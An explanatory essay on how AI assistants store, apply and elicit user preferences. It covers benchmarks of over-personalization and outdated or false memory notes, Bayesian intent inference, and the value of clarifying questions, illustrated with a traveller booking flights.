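Such notes save users from having to repeat themselves often, because people leave out of a request whatever they expect the listener to know or guess. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of "Book a flight for my trip", which leaves out the origin, the destination and the price. Without notes, an assistant has to guess the missing details or ask for them every time. The daughter whose mother finds changing planes hard would have to say so at every booking, and if she forgot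 once, her mother could end up on a connecting flight.

Some preferences are safer to store than others. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen et al., 2026) distinguishes preferences about how an assistant communicates, such as its tone, from preferences about a subject, such as an airline. Communication preferences are often stable across tasks, while subject preferences vary more with context. People state few of their preferences, so assistants often infer them from behaviour.

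### What happens to one request

Suppose the traveller is flying to a meeting. She looks at the usual three flights and types "I'd like the JetBlue flight." A typical assistant with a memory then goes through these steps:

1. It books the flight. The conversation still contains the three fares, the number of stops and the purpose of the trip.
2. A program condenses the conversation into short notes, one of which is "Prefers JetBlue". The occasion and the other two flights disappear here.
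3. The program files the note. Mem0, a commercial memory system that Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested in *PersonaMem-v3*, stores short dated facts and turns each into a list of numbers, so that notes on similar subjects have similar numbers.
4. Two months later, the traveller asks for a flight to Orlando for the school holidays. The program turns this request into numbers too, and retrieves the nearest notes. "Prefers JetBlue" is among them because both are about flights.
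5. The language model reads the note beside the new request, and recommends a one-stop JetBlue flight over a nonstop Delta flight at the same price.

She never gave her reason in the conversation, but the program supplied one by writing "prefers". If she had explained that she wanted a nonstop flight, the same short note would have left that out.

A fuller note would avoid most of this:

| | "Prefers JetBlue" | A fuller note |
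|---|---|---|
| Occasion | Missing | March, flying to a meeting |
| Options | Missing | JetBlue nonstop $340, American one stop $210, Delta one stop $260 |
| Her words | Missing | "I'd like the JetBlue flight" |
| Reason | A liking for the airline | None given |

With the fuller note, the assistant can repeat the travel agent's calculation. On his assumptions, the probability that she is loyal to JetBlue is 1/7 based on her choice of flight alone, and 1/3 if she also named the airline. She is still more likely to have wanted a nonstop flight, so the assistant should recommend Delta. The short note records her loyalty as certain. However, the fuller note takes up more space and reveals more about her if someone else reads it.

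### False records and misapplied records

If the traveller only wanted a nonstop flight, "Prefers JetBlue" is a *false record*, a note of a standing preference she never had. If she is loyal to JetBlue, the note is true, but the assistant can still *misapply* it, for example by choosing JetBlue for a colleague when she books his flight.

Both errors produce the same result, a JetBlue ticket that nobody wanted, but they need different remedies. To prevent false records, a designer has to change what the assistant saves. Misapplied records may be accurate, so the designer has to change how the assistant uses them. Most benchmarks test only for misapplication. They give a model some preferences, treat them as true, and check whether it uses them sensibly.

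### The user who wanted to sleep

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help with sleep. The memory program retrieves the note about rhythm because the note and the request both concern music, and the assistant recommends fast tracks.

Their benchmark, RPEval, contains many such pairs of a request and a preference. GPT-4.1 generated everyday requests and then preferences to go with each one. The model being tested has to classify each preference as one to ignore, one that should support the answer alongside more general suggestions, or one that should dominate the answer. Human annotators checked more than 1,000 pairs, and 953 went into the final test set. RPEval assumes the preferences are true, so it tests whether a model misapplies them and can't detect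 false records.

| | Should ignore | Should support | Should dominate | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6% | 84% | 24% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% | 51% |

When the correct answer was to ignore the preference, three of the four models were right less than a third of the time, which is worse than random guessing, even though the researchers had told them to judge whether the preference applied. With several preferences at once, people classified every one correctly 73 percent of the time, while the models did so between 2 and 6 percent of the time.

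Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, but their figures only partly support this. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, but Qwen2.5 7B, the smallest of the four models, did worst on single preferences. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are not a guide to current models.

### Why the user didn't mention her preference

To reduce these errors, Feng and colleagues treat a request as evidence about whether the user wants her stored preference applied. Their method, RP-Reasoner, starts from Bayes' rule:

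P(intent given request, notes) is proportional to P(request given intent, notes) × P(intent given notes)

For each possible intent, the program prompts a language model to write what a user with that intent would have typed, and to rate how close the real request is to it. The program ranks the intents by closeness, ranks them again by how plausible they are given the notes, and picks the one with the best combined rank. Someone who wanted sleep audio with a strong rhythm would probably have said so, because that is an unusual preference. A plain request for sleep audio therefore suggests that the preference for a strong rhythm doesn't apply. The travel agent used similar reasoning when he considered that his customer could have said "nonstop".

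But a user's silence about a preference is harder to interpret when she knows that the assistant keeps notes. Suppose an assistant has good reason to think that a traveller is loyal to JetBlue, and puts the probability that she wants JetBlue on her next trip at 0.8. She asks for "a flight to Denver on Friday". If she thinks the assistant has no memory, she would name the airline nine times in ten when she wanted it, so her silence lowers the probability to 0.29. If she expects the assistant to remember, she might name it only one time in ten, and the probability barely falls, to 0.78. The right booking therefore depends on whether she expects the assistant to remember.

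When models wrote full answers with several preferences to consider, RP-Reasoner raised the share of cases in which they handled every preference correctly from 1.3 to 24 percent. Feng and colleagues also tried it on cases that a commercial assistant had handled badly, where the share rose from 48 to 73 percent. Simply reminding the model to check whether each preference applied made no difference on RPEval and lowered the share to 13 percent on the commercial cases. Because the commercial cases were all known failures, they don't show how often RP-Reasoner would spoil a good answer.

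### Judging that a preference doesn't apply, then using it anyway

*Over-personalization* means applying a user's preferences where the context rules them out. A model may do this because it fails to identify a preference as irrelevant, or because it identifies the preference as irrelevant but applies it anyway. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) separated these explanations in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* by giving models the same notes and requests under different instructions.

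In one condition, the model only labelled each preference "apply" or "suppress". In another, it only wrote an answer, and GPT-5.4 rated from 1 to 10 how much the answer reflected preferences that it should have suppressed. The researchers call this rating leakage. These are the results on BenchPreS, a benchmark of whether models respect communication norms when they use stored preferences:

| Model | Preferences correctly suppressed, labels only | Leakage, answer only | Leakage, after labelling in a separate step |
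|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 84% | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 79% | 9.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91% | 9.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99% | 9.4 | 1.1 |

Gemma identified almost every preference that it should have left out, but still used nearly all of them in its answers. The last column shows a simple remedy, in which the model first labels the preferences in a separate request and then receives those labels along with the instruction to answer.

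They also asked models to label the preferences and then answer in one go. The labels got worse. Ministral 3 8B correctly suppressed 19 percent of the preferences, down from 84 percent, and then wrote an answer that followed its mistaken labels. In nearly every combination of model and dataset, answers followed wrong labels more often than they disregarded right ones. Models that reasoned at length before answering had the same problem.

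To find out why the labels changed, Jang and colleagues measured how strongly each model leaned towards "apply" at the moment of labelling:

score = log P(apply) − log P(suppress)

The instruction to answer raised the scores of relevant and irrelevant preferences together. For Ministral 3 8B on BenchPreS, the average increase was about 3, which multiplies the odds of "apply" by 20. Telling the model to label the preferences and then write "Task completed." had hardly any effect, so the increase came from the prospect of writing an answer, not from the extra step. Confusion would have made relevant and irrelevant preferences harder to tell apart, but in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model distinguished them as well as before, within a margin the researchers had set in advance.

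Subtracting a fixed amount from every score therefore corrected much of the error, raising Ministral 3 8B's rate of correct suppression on BenchPreS from 15 to 71 percent in the cases set aside for this test.

The remedies worked less well on RPEval, which Jang and colleagues translated from Chinese into English. Labelling in a separate step reduced leakage from more than 8 to about 5 when the notes stated the preferences outright, but by only one or two points when the model had to gather the preferences from past conversations. The labels were also less reliable on RPEval. Even when the notes were explicit, the models marked between 19 and 26 percent of irrelevant preferences "apply". They still did much better than the older models that Feng and colleagues tested on the same benchmark. The newer models also had only two labels to choose from and read the English translation, so it isn't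 clear which of these differences helped.

Both studies assumed that the stored preferences were true. A separate labelling step would not protect the traveller who only wanted a nonstop flight, because "Prefers JetBlue" would look highly relevant to her next booking.

### Private, repetitive and outdated preferences

*PersonaMem-v3* tests a wider range of unwanted uses. Jiang and colleagues began with more than a million anonymised records of real social media activity, such as likes and skipped posts, and resampled them into 200 users. GPT-5.5 then wrote conversations, messages and calendars to match. In one task, the assistant has to answer a general question unrelated to the user's tastes. In another, it has information about a painful event, such as a miscarriage or the loss of a job, and has to help with something else without mentioning the event. Other tasks test whether it keeps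 returning to the same interest, or uses information after the user has asked it not to.

The researchers compared models that read a user's whole history with models that read a short profile they had written from it. Claude Opus 4.8 searched the history for itself. Higher scores mean fewer unwanted uses:

| Task | GPT-5.5, history | GPT-5.5, profile | Gemini 3.5 Flash, history | Gemini 3.5 Flash, profile | Claude Opus 4.8, search |
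|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question | 85 | 78 | 75 | 78 | 87 |
| Painful event | 64 | 63 | 38 | 60 | 73 |
| Awkward or forbidden use | 79 | 73 | 60 | 71 | 83 |
| Repetition in a feed | 76 | 85 | 67 | 78 | 61 |
| Repetition in a chatbot | 96 | 90 | 92 | 98 | 81 |

On the first three tasks, GPT-5.5 showed less restraint with a profile than with the full history, while Gemini showed more. Jiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 treats everything in a tidy profile as safe to use. Gemini seems to focus on sensitive events when it reads them in full, but more often treats them as background when it reads a summary. When the researchers swapped the profiles, both models did better with the one GPT-5.5 had written. So the way an assistant words its notes can affect how it uses them, even if the notes describe the same person.

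Some preferences are true when the assistant saves them but later expire. The traveller with a voucher had good reason to choose JetBlue until she used the voucher. *PersonaMem-v3* tests this with short-lived interests such as planning a cruise or shipping a car. GPT-5.5 relied on the outdated interest in 26 percent of its answers when it used a profile it had written itself, and in 51 percent when it used Mem0's notes. Mem0 dates its notes, but it retrieves those closest in subject to the request, so an old note about cruises may still come up first.

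These tasks mostly test for misapplication. The benchmark's closest test of false records is a task that needs a personal fact the user has never shared. Scores for not making one up ranged from 47 to 89 percent. This task tests whether a model invents a fact while answering, not whether it saves a plausible but wrong conclusion drawn from a real request.

### When repetition is good evidence

Designers can avoid many false records by waiting for more evidence. When Jiang and colleagues built their users, they gave one point to each deliberate action that supported a preference, such as a like, and half a point to each indirect sign, such as lingering on a post. A long-term preference needed at least 20 points, or 50 if the evidence was indirect. Social media supplies that much evidence within weeks, but someone who books four flights a year would need five years to reach 20 points. The study's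 records also cover only 30 days, so even a "long-term" preference may not last until next summer.

Yoon and colleagues study how an assistant can learn preferences that a user has never stated. In their example, a user books a cheap restaurant, visits a free attraction and rents a compact car. Later she asks for a flight without saying which class. She has never booked a flight with this assistant or said that she likes to save money, but it can infer from her earlier choices that she would want economy.

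One scheme separates the details of a request into *what* the user wants done and *how*. Destinations and dates belong to the "what". They change with each request, so the assistant should not carry them over or treat a Friday flight to Denver as evidence that the traveller likes Denver or Fridays. Price range and flight class belong to the "how" and may reflect a lasting preference.

Their benchmark has 4,695 test cases, built from 459 histories that average about 15 conversations each. The missing detail may have come up repeatedly in the history, once or never. A single appearance may be incidental, so the assistant has to look for support elsewhere. The scores below are averages over five models, for requests that gave no details at all. They run up to 100, and fall both when the assistant omits a detail and when it supplies a wrong one:

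| What the model consults | Detail came up repeatedly | Once | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 49 | 39 | 18 |
| Mem0's notes | 41 | 37 | 16 |
| PREFINE's hypothesis | 78 | 72 | 32 |

PREFINE is the researchers' own method. After each conversation, a language model proposes a hypothesis about the user, such as "chooses affordable options". A second step checks the hypothesis against everything the user has done and sends it back for revision if the evidence is weak. This check accounted for most of the improvement. In a comparison on three of the models, the score was 13 when the program revised its hypotheses five times without checking them, and 58 when it checked them. The check requires a record of earlier conversations, so an assistant that saved only "Prefers JetBlue" could not perform it.

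The benchmark can detect when an assistant infers the wrong preference, but not when it infers one from choices that don't reflect any. Yoon and colleagues gave every user a real preference that lasts across conversations, and ensured that more choices supported it than went against it. Real users may repeat a choice because they have no alternative. One of the benchmark's five preferences is for doing things alone, which the assistant infers from bookings for one person. A widow or a travelling salesman could make the same bookings without preferring to be alone.

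Repetition is good evidence only when someone without the preference would probably have chosen differently. Suppose a customer books JetBlue ten times without comment. The travel agent starts, as before, with one loyal customer in ten, six who want a nonstop flight and three who want the cheapest:

| Her ten bookings | Probability that she is loyal |
|---|---|
| JetBlue is the only airline on the route | 0.10 |
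| The same three flights each time, with JetBlue the only nonstop | 0.14 |
| As above five times, and five times with a nonstop Delta flight at JetBlue's price | 0.84 |

On the route with one airline, the agent learns no more from ten bookings than from none, and when the customer chooses from the same three flights each time, he learns no more from ten bookings than from one. The last row assumes that a customer who only wants a nonstop flight picks between JetBlue and Delta at random each time. Each booking of JetBlue over Delta then doubles the odds that the customer is loyal to JetBlue. But if she picked JetBlue at random the first time and then stuck with it out of habit, the five bookings count as one and the probability of loyalty is only 0.25.

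An assistant can also create the repetition itself. If it books JetBlue because of its own note and the traveller accepts, her history gains another JetBlue booking, which shows only that she didn't mind enough to object. If the assistant counts that booking as her own choice, the evidence for a false note will seem to grow each time the assistant acts on it. To prevent this, the assistant would have to record who chose each flight.

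Different kinds of choices are better evidence of a preference than the same choice repeated. A route served by only one airline might explain why someone keeps booking economy, but not why they also eat in cheap restaurants and rent small cars. A tight budget or an employer's expense rules could explain all three. The assistant would then be right to book economy for now, but its note would become wrong if the person found a better-paid job.

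### What users prefer

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study of whether people think an assistant's memory of them improves its answers, which none of these benchmarks measures. The 87 participants used their own past questions to ChatGPT. Each participant had ChatGPT write a profile from their earlier conversations, edited it, and added recent events from their life. For each question, a model wrote one answer with nine retrieved notes and another with none. The participant then chose between the answers without being told which one used the notes.

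| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with notes | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use notes only if they clearly help | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Use notes where relevant | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| Use notes whenever possible | 35% | 49% | 16% |

The averages combine very different results for different models. With the middle instruction, participants preferred the answers with notes more than half the time when GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 5 wrote the answers. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 60 percent preferred the answer without notes and 31 percent preferred the one with notes.

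One participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. Without notes, the model asked what "them" meant. With a note about a trilogy of Spider-Man films, it suggested one film a night, and the participant slightly preferred this answer. Another participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The model used a note that this person was most productive around noon and suggested working from 12 to 2, but the participant thought the general advice given without notes was much better. ChatGPT had been instructed to mark its guesses as inferred when writing profiles, but the note the model retrieved had no such label, so the model had no indication of whether the participant had ever said this.

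The study probably makes memory look more noticeable than it usually is, because the researchers chose questions for which the notes substantially changed the answer. When ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they favoured the same answer only 68 percent of the time.

Language models were poor judges of what participants wanted. When people had a clear preference, they chose the answer with notes 45 percent of the time, while GPT-5.2, given the same notes, chose it 67 percent of the time. The benchmarks described above also use language models as judges. They are less prone to this bias when the judge's instructions specify which preferences the answer should leave out, but a developer who only asks a model which answer is better could train an assistant to mention its notes more than users would like.

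The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts people's choices from 12 features of the two answers. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for GPT-5.2. Longer answers and more headings had the largest effects. Participants also tended to favour the answer with notes when the notes were relevant to the question and supported what the answer assumed about the participants. They tended to reject it when it assumed more than they had said.

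## When to infer a goal and when to ask

An assistant that is unsure what a user wants can ask, but sometimes the answer is obvious enough that a question would only waste the user's time. Suppose a passenger at a railway station asks the information clerk, "When does the next train to Montreal leave?" and he replies, "At 6:15 at Gate 7." She didn't ask about the gate, but he is right to mention it. *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence* (Perrault, Allen and Cohen, 1978) uses this exchange to show how a listener can work out a speaker's plan and help with it.

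They treat speaking as one kind of action among others. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before someone can do it, and effects, which are usually why she does it. The clerk can therefore reason backwards from the question to a goal, and then forwards to whatever might get in the way:

1. The passenger wants to know when the train leaves.
2. People at a station who want to know this usually want to board the train.
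3. To board it, she has to be at the right gate at the right time.
4. She has asked only about the time, so she may not know the gate.
5. The clerk knows the gate and can tell her.

The same reasoning explains why "It's closed" is a good answer to "Where's the nearest service station?" Directions alone would mislead a driver who wants petrol.

Perrault and Allen's *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (1980) described a computer program that simulated the clerk. It read simple English sentences and worked out what the passenger was requesting or telling the clerk. None of its rules guaranteed a true conclusion, so it rated how plausible each conclusion was. For example, it gave a lower rating to any explanation in which the speaker was trying to achieve something that was already true. "Can you pass the salt?" is unlikely to be a question about ability, because the speaker can already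 see that the listener is able to pass it.

The travel agent makes the same kind of inference when he treats "I'd like the JetBlue flight" as an instruction to book it. This is as easy for him as the inference about the gate is for the clerk.

### Why the clerk can guess

Few goals are likely at a station. The researchers let the clerk assume that passengers want either to board a train or to meet one. With only these two possibilities, he can understand a passenger even when her question has no verb, as in "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" The train is leaving his station, so she must want to board it. She already knows the time, so she probably needs the gate.

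The clerk also only has to help with one trip. He doesn't need to know why the passenger is going to Montreal, or whether she would rather have taken the bus. Even if she is seeing off a friend, she needs the same gate. If he is wrong and she already knew the gate, she has lost about a second.

The right inference depends on who is speaking. "Do you know when the train leaves?" is normally a request for the time. But Perrault and Allen point out that a parent leaving a child at the station may want only a yes, as reassurance that the child knows.

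They also describe a shop assistant who hears "Where are the steaks?" and replies, "How many do you want?" He infers that the customer wants to buy steaks, but his reply is a question, so she can easily correct him if she only wanted to see the prices.

### The value of a question

For the next booking, the travel agent's client has let him choose between a one-stop JetBlue flight and a nonstop Delta flight at the same price. Under the assumptions in the first calculation, her earlier request implies a 1/3 probability that she is loyal to JetBlue and a 2/3 probability that she wanted a nonstop flight. Thinking harder about her plan for the first trip won't help him choose, because she would have planned to take the JetBlue flight in either case.

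Suppose the wrong ticket would cost her $150 in fees and inconvenience. If the agent books Delta, he will be wrong one time in three, so his best guess has an expected cost of $50. If he books JetBlue, the expected cost is $100. A question that settled the matter would remove the $50, so he should ask it if answering costs her less than that in time and annoyance. In general:

value of a question = expected cost of the best guess without the answer − expected cost of the best guess with it

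The value falls if the agent is nearly certain already, or if a mistake is cheap to put right:

| Situation | Chance that the best guess is wrong | Cost of a wrong booking | Value of a question that settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The booking above | 1 in 3 | $150 | $50 |
| The agent is nearly certain | 1 in 50 | $150 | $3 |
| She can change the ticket free, with $6 of trouble | 1 in 3 | $6 | $2 |
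| Both | 1 in 50 | $6 | $0.12 |

If answering costs the traveller $5, the agent should ask in the first case and guess in the others. With $150 at stake, the agent should guess only if it is at least about 97 percent sure.

A free change limits the loss only if she notices the mistake in time. If she has a 50% chance of noticing and otherwise loses the full $150, a wrong booking costs $78 on average, and asking the question is worth $26.

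One mistake may also cost more than the other. A customer loyal to JetBlue may lose only $60 worth of satisfaction on a nonstop Delta flight, while one who hates changing planes loses $150 worth on the one-stop JetBlue flight. Booking Delta then has an expected cost of $20, so asking the customer is worth $20, although the agent is as unsure as before which kind of customer she is.

An answer may also be useful on later trips. Suppose the agent faces the same choice on three trips, and the traveller wouldn't complain about a wrong ticket. Asking once before the first trip would save an expected $150. If she would complain after the first mistake, the agent would learn her preference then, and asking would save only $50.

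### Which question to ask

The agent could show the traveller the new flights and ask which one she wants. This gets her the right ticket for this trip even if he would never have thought of her reason. But she has to read the list, which takes longer if there are fifty flights, and he will have to ask again next time unless her choice happens to show whether she cares about the airline or the number of stops.

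"Do you usually prefer JetBlue?" is easier to answer, but it can be worthless. Of the 225 customers in the first calculation who asked for "the JetBlue flight", 75 were loyal and 150 wanted a nonstop. Suppose all the loyal customers say yes, and so do 75 of the others, because JetBlue has most of the nonstop flights from their home airport. After a "no", the agent books Delta, as he would have without asking. After a "yes", the customer is equally likely to be loyal or to want a nonstop, so the agent will be wrong half the time whichever airline he books. He makes 75 mistakes in 225 bookings, as many as if he had never asked.

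"Why this one?" works best while the traveller is making the original request and still remembers her reason. It can also turn up reasons that the agent didn't have on his list:

| The traveller | "Do you usually prefer JetBlue?" | "Why this one?" |
|---|---|---|
| is loyal to JetBlue | "Yes" | "I like the airline" |
| wants a nonstop flight | "Yes" or "no" | "It's nonstop" |
| has a voucher | "Not really" | "I have a voucher" |
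| is joining a colleague | "Not really" | "My colleague is on it" |
| is booking for her mother | "Not really" | "My mother finds changing planes hard" |
| believes it lands earliest | "Yes" or "no" | "It gets in first" |

The last traveller gains the most, because once she gives her reason, the agent can tell her she has misread the timetable, and she can change her mind before she pays.

"Why this one?" can fail because people can answer it at any level of detail. "It suited me best" is true but uninformative. The agent can avoid such answers by asking about particular features, for example, "Did the airline matter, or was it the nonstop?"

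Peng and colleagues tested questions of this kind in 2024. They first used simulated people who judged pairs of mushrooms that differed in six features, such as colour, weight and smell. Some said only which mushroom they preferred overall. Others also compared the two feature by feature, said which features had mattered, or did both. The program needed the fewest pairs to learn the preferences when it had both kinds of extra answer, and the most when it had only the overall preference. The gain was largest when few features mattered, which is probably common among travellers.

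The program limits what it infers from features that a person didn't mention. Suppose the traveller prefers the nonstop JetBlue flight at $340 to the one-stop Delta flight at $260, and says that the stop decided it. The program would infer that she would still choose the nonstop flight if the fares or the airlines were swapped. It would not infer that she would pay $900, because that fare wasn't in the pair she judged.

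Peng and colleagues then put such questions to 36 people, and the results were similar. Those who had to compare every feature found it harder to describe their preferences than those who gave only an overall preference. Those who could also say which features mattered did not report significantly more difficulty, but with 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference. The researchers had also told everyone which mushrooms to prefer, so nobody had to work out what they wanted.

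### Teaching language models to ask

Recent experiments have tested whether language models can choose good questions themselves. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues trained a small model to ask broad questions first and then narrower ones. They used profiles of people's film tastes, which a language model had written from those people's ratings. A larger model ordered each profile from general to specific and wrote questions that would reveal its contents. The researchers then removed the answers one at a time, most specific first, and trained the small model to ask for the answer they had just removed.

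The model learned to ask about genre and decade first, then directors and visual style, and finally details such as special effects. To test it, the researchers had it question another language model, which played the user and looked up its answers in the profile. They then compared the original profile with the one the model had pieced together after at most ten questions. Training raised the score on ROUGE, a measure of how much wording two texts share, from 0.40 to 0.68, and on BLEU, a similar measure, from 0.28 to 0.49.

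These scores show that the model recovered more of the profile, but not that it would recommend better films. They also depend on how well the simulated user answers. When the researchers trained the simulated user to find answers more reliably, even the untrained questioner scored higher.

In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) tested the final answer instead. In one task, a simulated user asks for advice on a topic such as shopping or restaurants, and reveals its one to three preferences only when asked. The assistant can ask ten questions, and it succeeds if its advice fits every preference. GPT-4o both plays the user and judges the advice.

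The researchers tested four models from 2023 and 2024 and found that success depended heavily on the topic. With three hidden preferences, all four succeeded about 90 percent of the time on medical care, but only 20 to 50 percent of the time on shopping. (Their summary gives an overall range of 32 to 98 percent, which doesn't quite fit the shopping figure.) Each topic had only ten users, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

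The order of the questions also mattered here. One simulated user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o mini asked about cuisine, then the type of restaurant, and its third question, about dietary restrictions, revealed that the user avoided spice. Qwen2.5 7B asked about cuisine, regions of India, dishes from one region and local festivals, and only asked about dietary restrictions in its fifth question.

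In many failures, the assistant asked the right question and learned the person's preference, but contradicted it later in the conversation or followed it only partly in its advice. A travel agent who asks a customer about stops, learns that she wants a nonstop flight, and then books her a connection has wasted her time with both the question and the booking.

Tsaknakis and colleagues also tried showing the user a draft. In a document-summarising task, the assistant included a summary with each question, and the user could comment on the summary instead of answering. Success rose from 64–80 percent to 80–100 percent, depending on the model and the type of document. The researchers doubt that real users would often take so much trouble. But a travel agent can make responding easy by saying, "I'm about to book the nonstop Delta flight. Is that all right?" The traveller can just say yes or,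 if loyal to JetBlue, object to Delta.

### Training on the most informative question

A newer experiment uses Bayes' rule to choose the questions. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) wrote a program that keeps an estimate of what the user wants and asks the question that should most reduce the uncertainty in that estimate. If the question is yes-or-no and the answer is reliable, this is the question whose two answers are closest to equally likely. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, to imitate the program.

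One task is to recommend a film. The simulated user gives a hidden weight to each of eight attributes. The assistant asks up to ten questions, each about which of two films the user prefers. These films all come from a list the user has already seen. The assistant then recommends one of 40 other films.

| Assistant | Recommended the user's best film |
|---|---|
| Llama before training | 3% |
| Trained to imitate the program's questions and recommendations | 9% |
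| Also trained to write down its estimates, but by a program that asked at random | 18% |
| Trained to imitate the informative questions and write down its estimates | 35% |
| The program itself | 41% |

Picking the single best film is a strict test. On the main score, the best film gets 100 and a random one gets about 50. The training raised Llama's main score from 50.4 to 90.0, close to the program's 92.9.

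The model that only imitated the program's actions asked good questions and gathered much of the information it needed, but couldn't turn the answers into a good recommendation. It did much better when it wrote down its estimate of the user's weights as it went along.

The skill didn't carry over to new kinds of task. Models trained on two of the three tasks did no better on the third than the untrained model. But the two tasks besides the film one were guessing a word and working out hidden logic circuits, so this doesn't show whether practice with films would help with flights.

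Unlike the calculation with the $150 ticket, the program's rule for choosing questions ignores what a mistake would cost. Suppose the agent thinks his client is equally likely to want a window or an aisle seat. He is less uncertain about JetBlue, where the odds are 1 to 2. Under Li and colleagues' rule, he would therefore ask about the seat first, even if she could change seats in a moment and the wrong flight would cost her $150. The omission matters less for their films, because all the weights can affect the recommendation.

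### Answers also need interpreting

The agent has to interpret the traveller's answer just as he had to interpret her request, because its meaning also depends on context. "Yes, I usually prefer JetBlue" may mean that she likes the airline, or only that it flies nonstop from her airport. She may also be forming the preference as she answers, if people construct some of their preferences when asked.

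The wording of a question can change the answer even if the person's preferences stay the same. A simulated visitor to Mumbai had the same instructions in two conversations. When GPT-4o mini asked which cuisine the visitor enjoyed most, the visitor named Indian, Italian and Chinese food. When Qwen asked what the visitor wanted to try during the visit, the answer was authentic Indian dishes. An assistant that saved only the answers would have recorded different tastes for the same visitor.

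Asking can therefore make the problem much smaller, though it doesn't remove it, because the agent chooses the context of the answer. The original request was hard to interpret because the only JetBlue flight was also the only nonstop one. The agent can separate the two by asking, "If JetBlue had a stop and Delta was nonstop at the same price, which would you want?" A traveller loyal to JetBlue would still choose it, while one who wants a nonstop flight would choose Delta.

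Her answer doesn't have to be perfectly reliable to be useful. If travellers of both types misreport what they would want one time in ten, asking still cuts the expected cost of a wrong booking from $50 to $15, so the question is worth $35. It becomes worthless only if they misreport at least one time in three, because the agent's own guess is wrong that often.

The agent can settle other doubts with similar questions. "Would you say the same for a holiday?" tests whether the preference depends on the kind of trip. "Would you still want the nonstop flight if it cost $200 more?" helps show how much extra she would pay to fly nonstop. If the agent adds that he will use her answer for all her bookings this year, she has a reason to mention exceptions, and he can infer more from what she leaves out.

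He should save the question with the answer, because a "yes" can't be understood without it. Montazeralghaem and colleagues found that their trained model repeated itself less and did better when its notes included both questions and answers.

But the agent can't ask about every situation, and people don't always do what they say they would, as Qiu and colleagues found when people chose flights for themselves.

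Simulated users can't show how serious this problem is. In all three recent experiments, the users' preferences were fixed before the conversation began, and their role was to report them. The Mumbai visitor discussed Indian food for several turns without mentioning that they avoid spice entirely, which a real person would probably have brought up. Simulated users also don't get annoyed. The researchers limited or counted the questions, but no user gave up halfway or went to another assistant, so the agent can't learn from these experiments whether a question costs his client 50 cents or $50. To find out, researchers would have to question real travellers, record how many stop answering, and compare the answers with the flights they later pay for.
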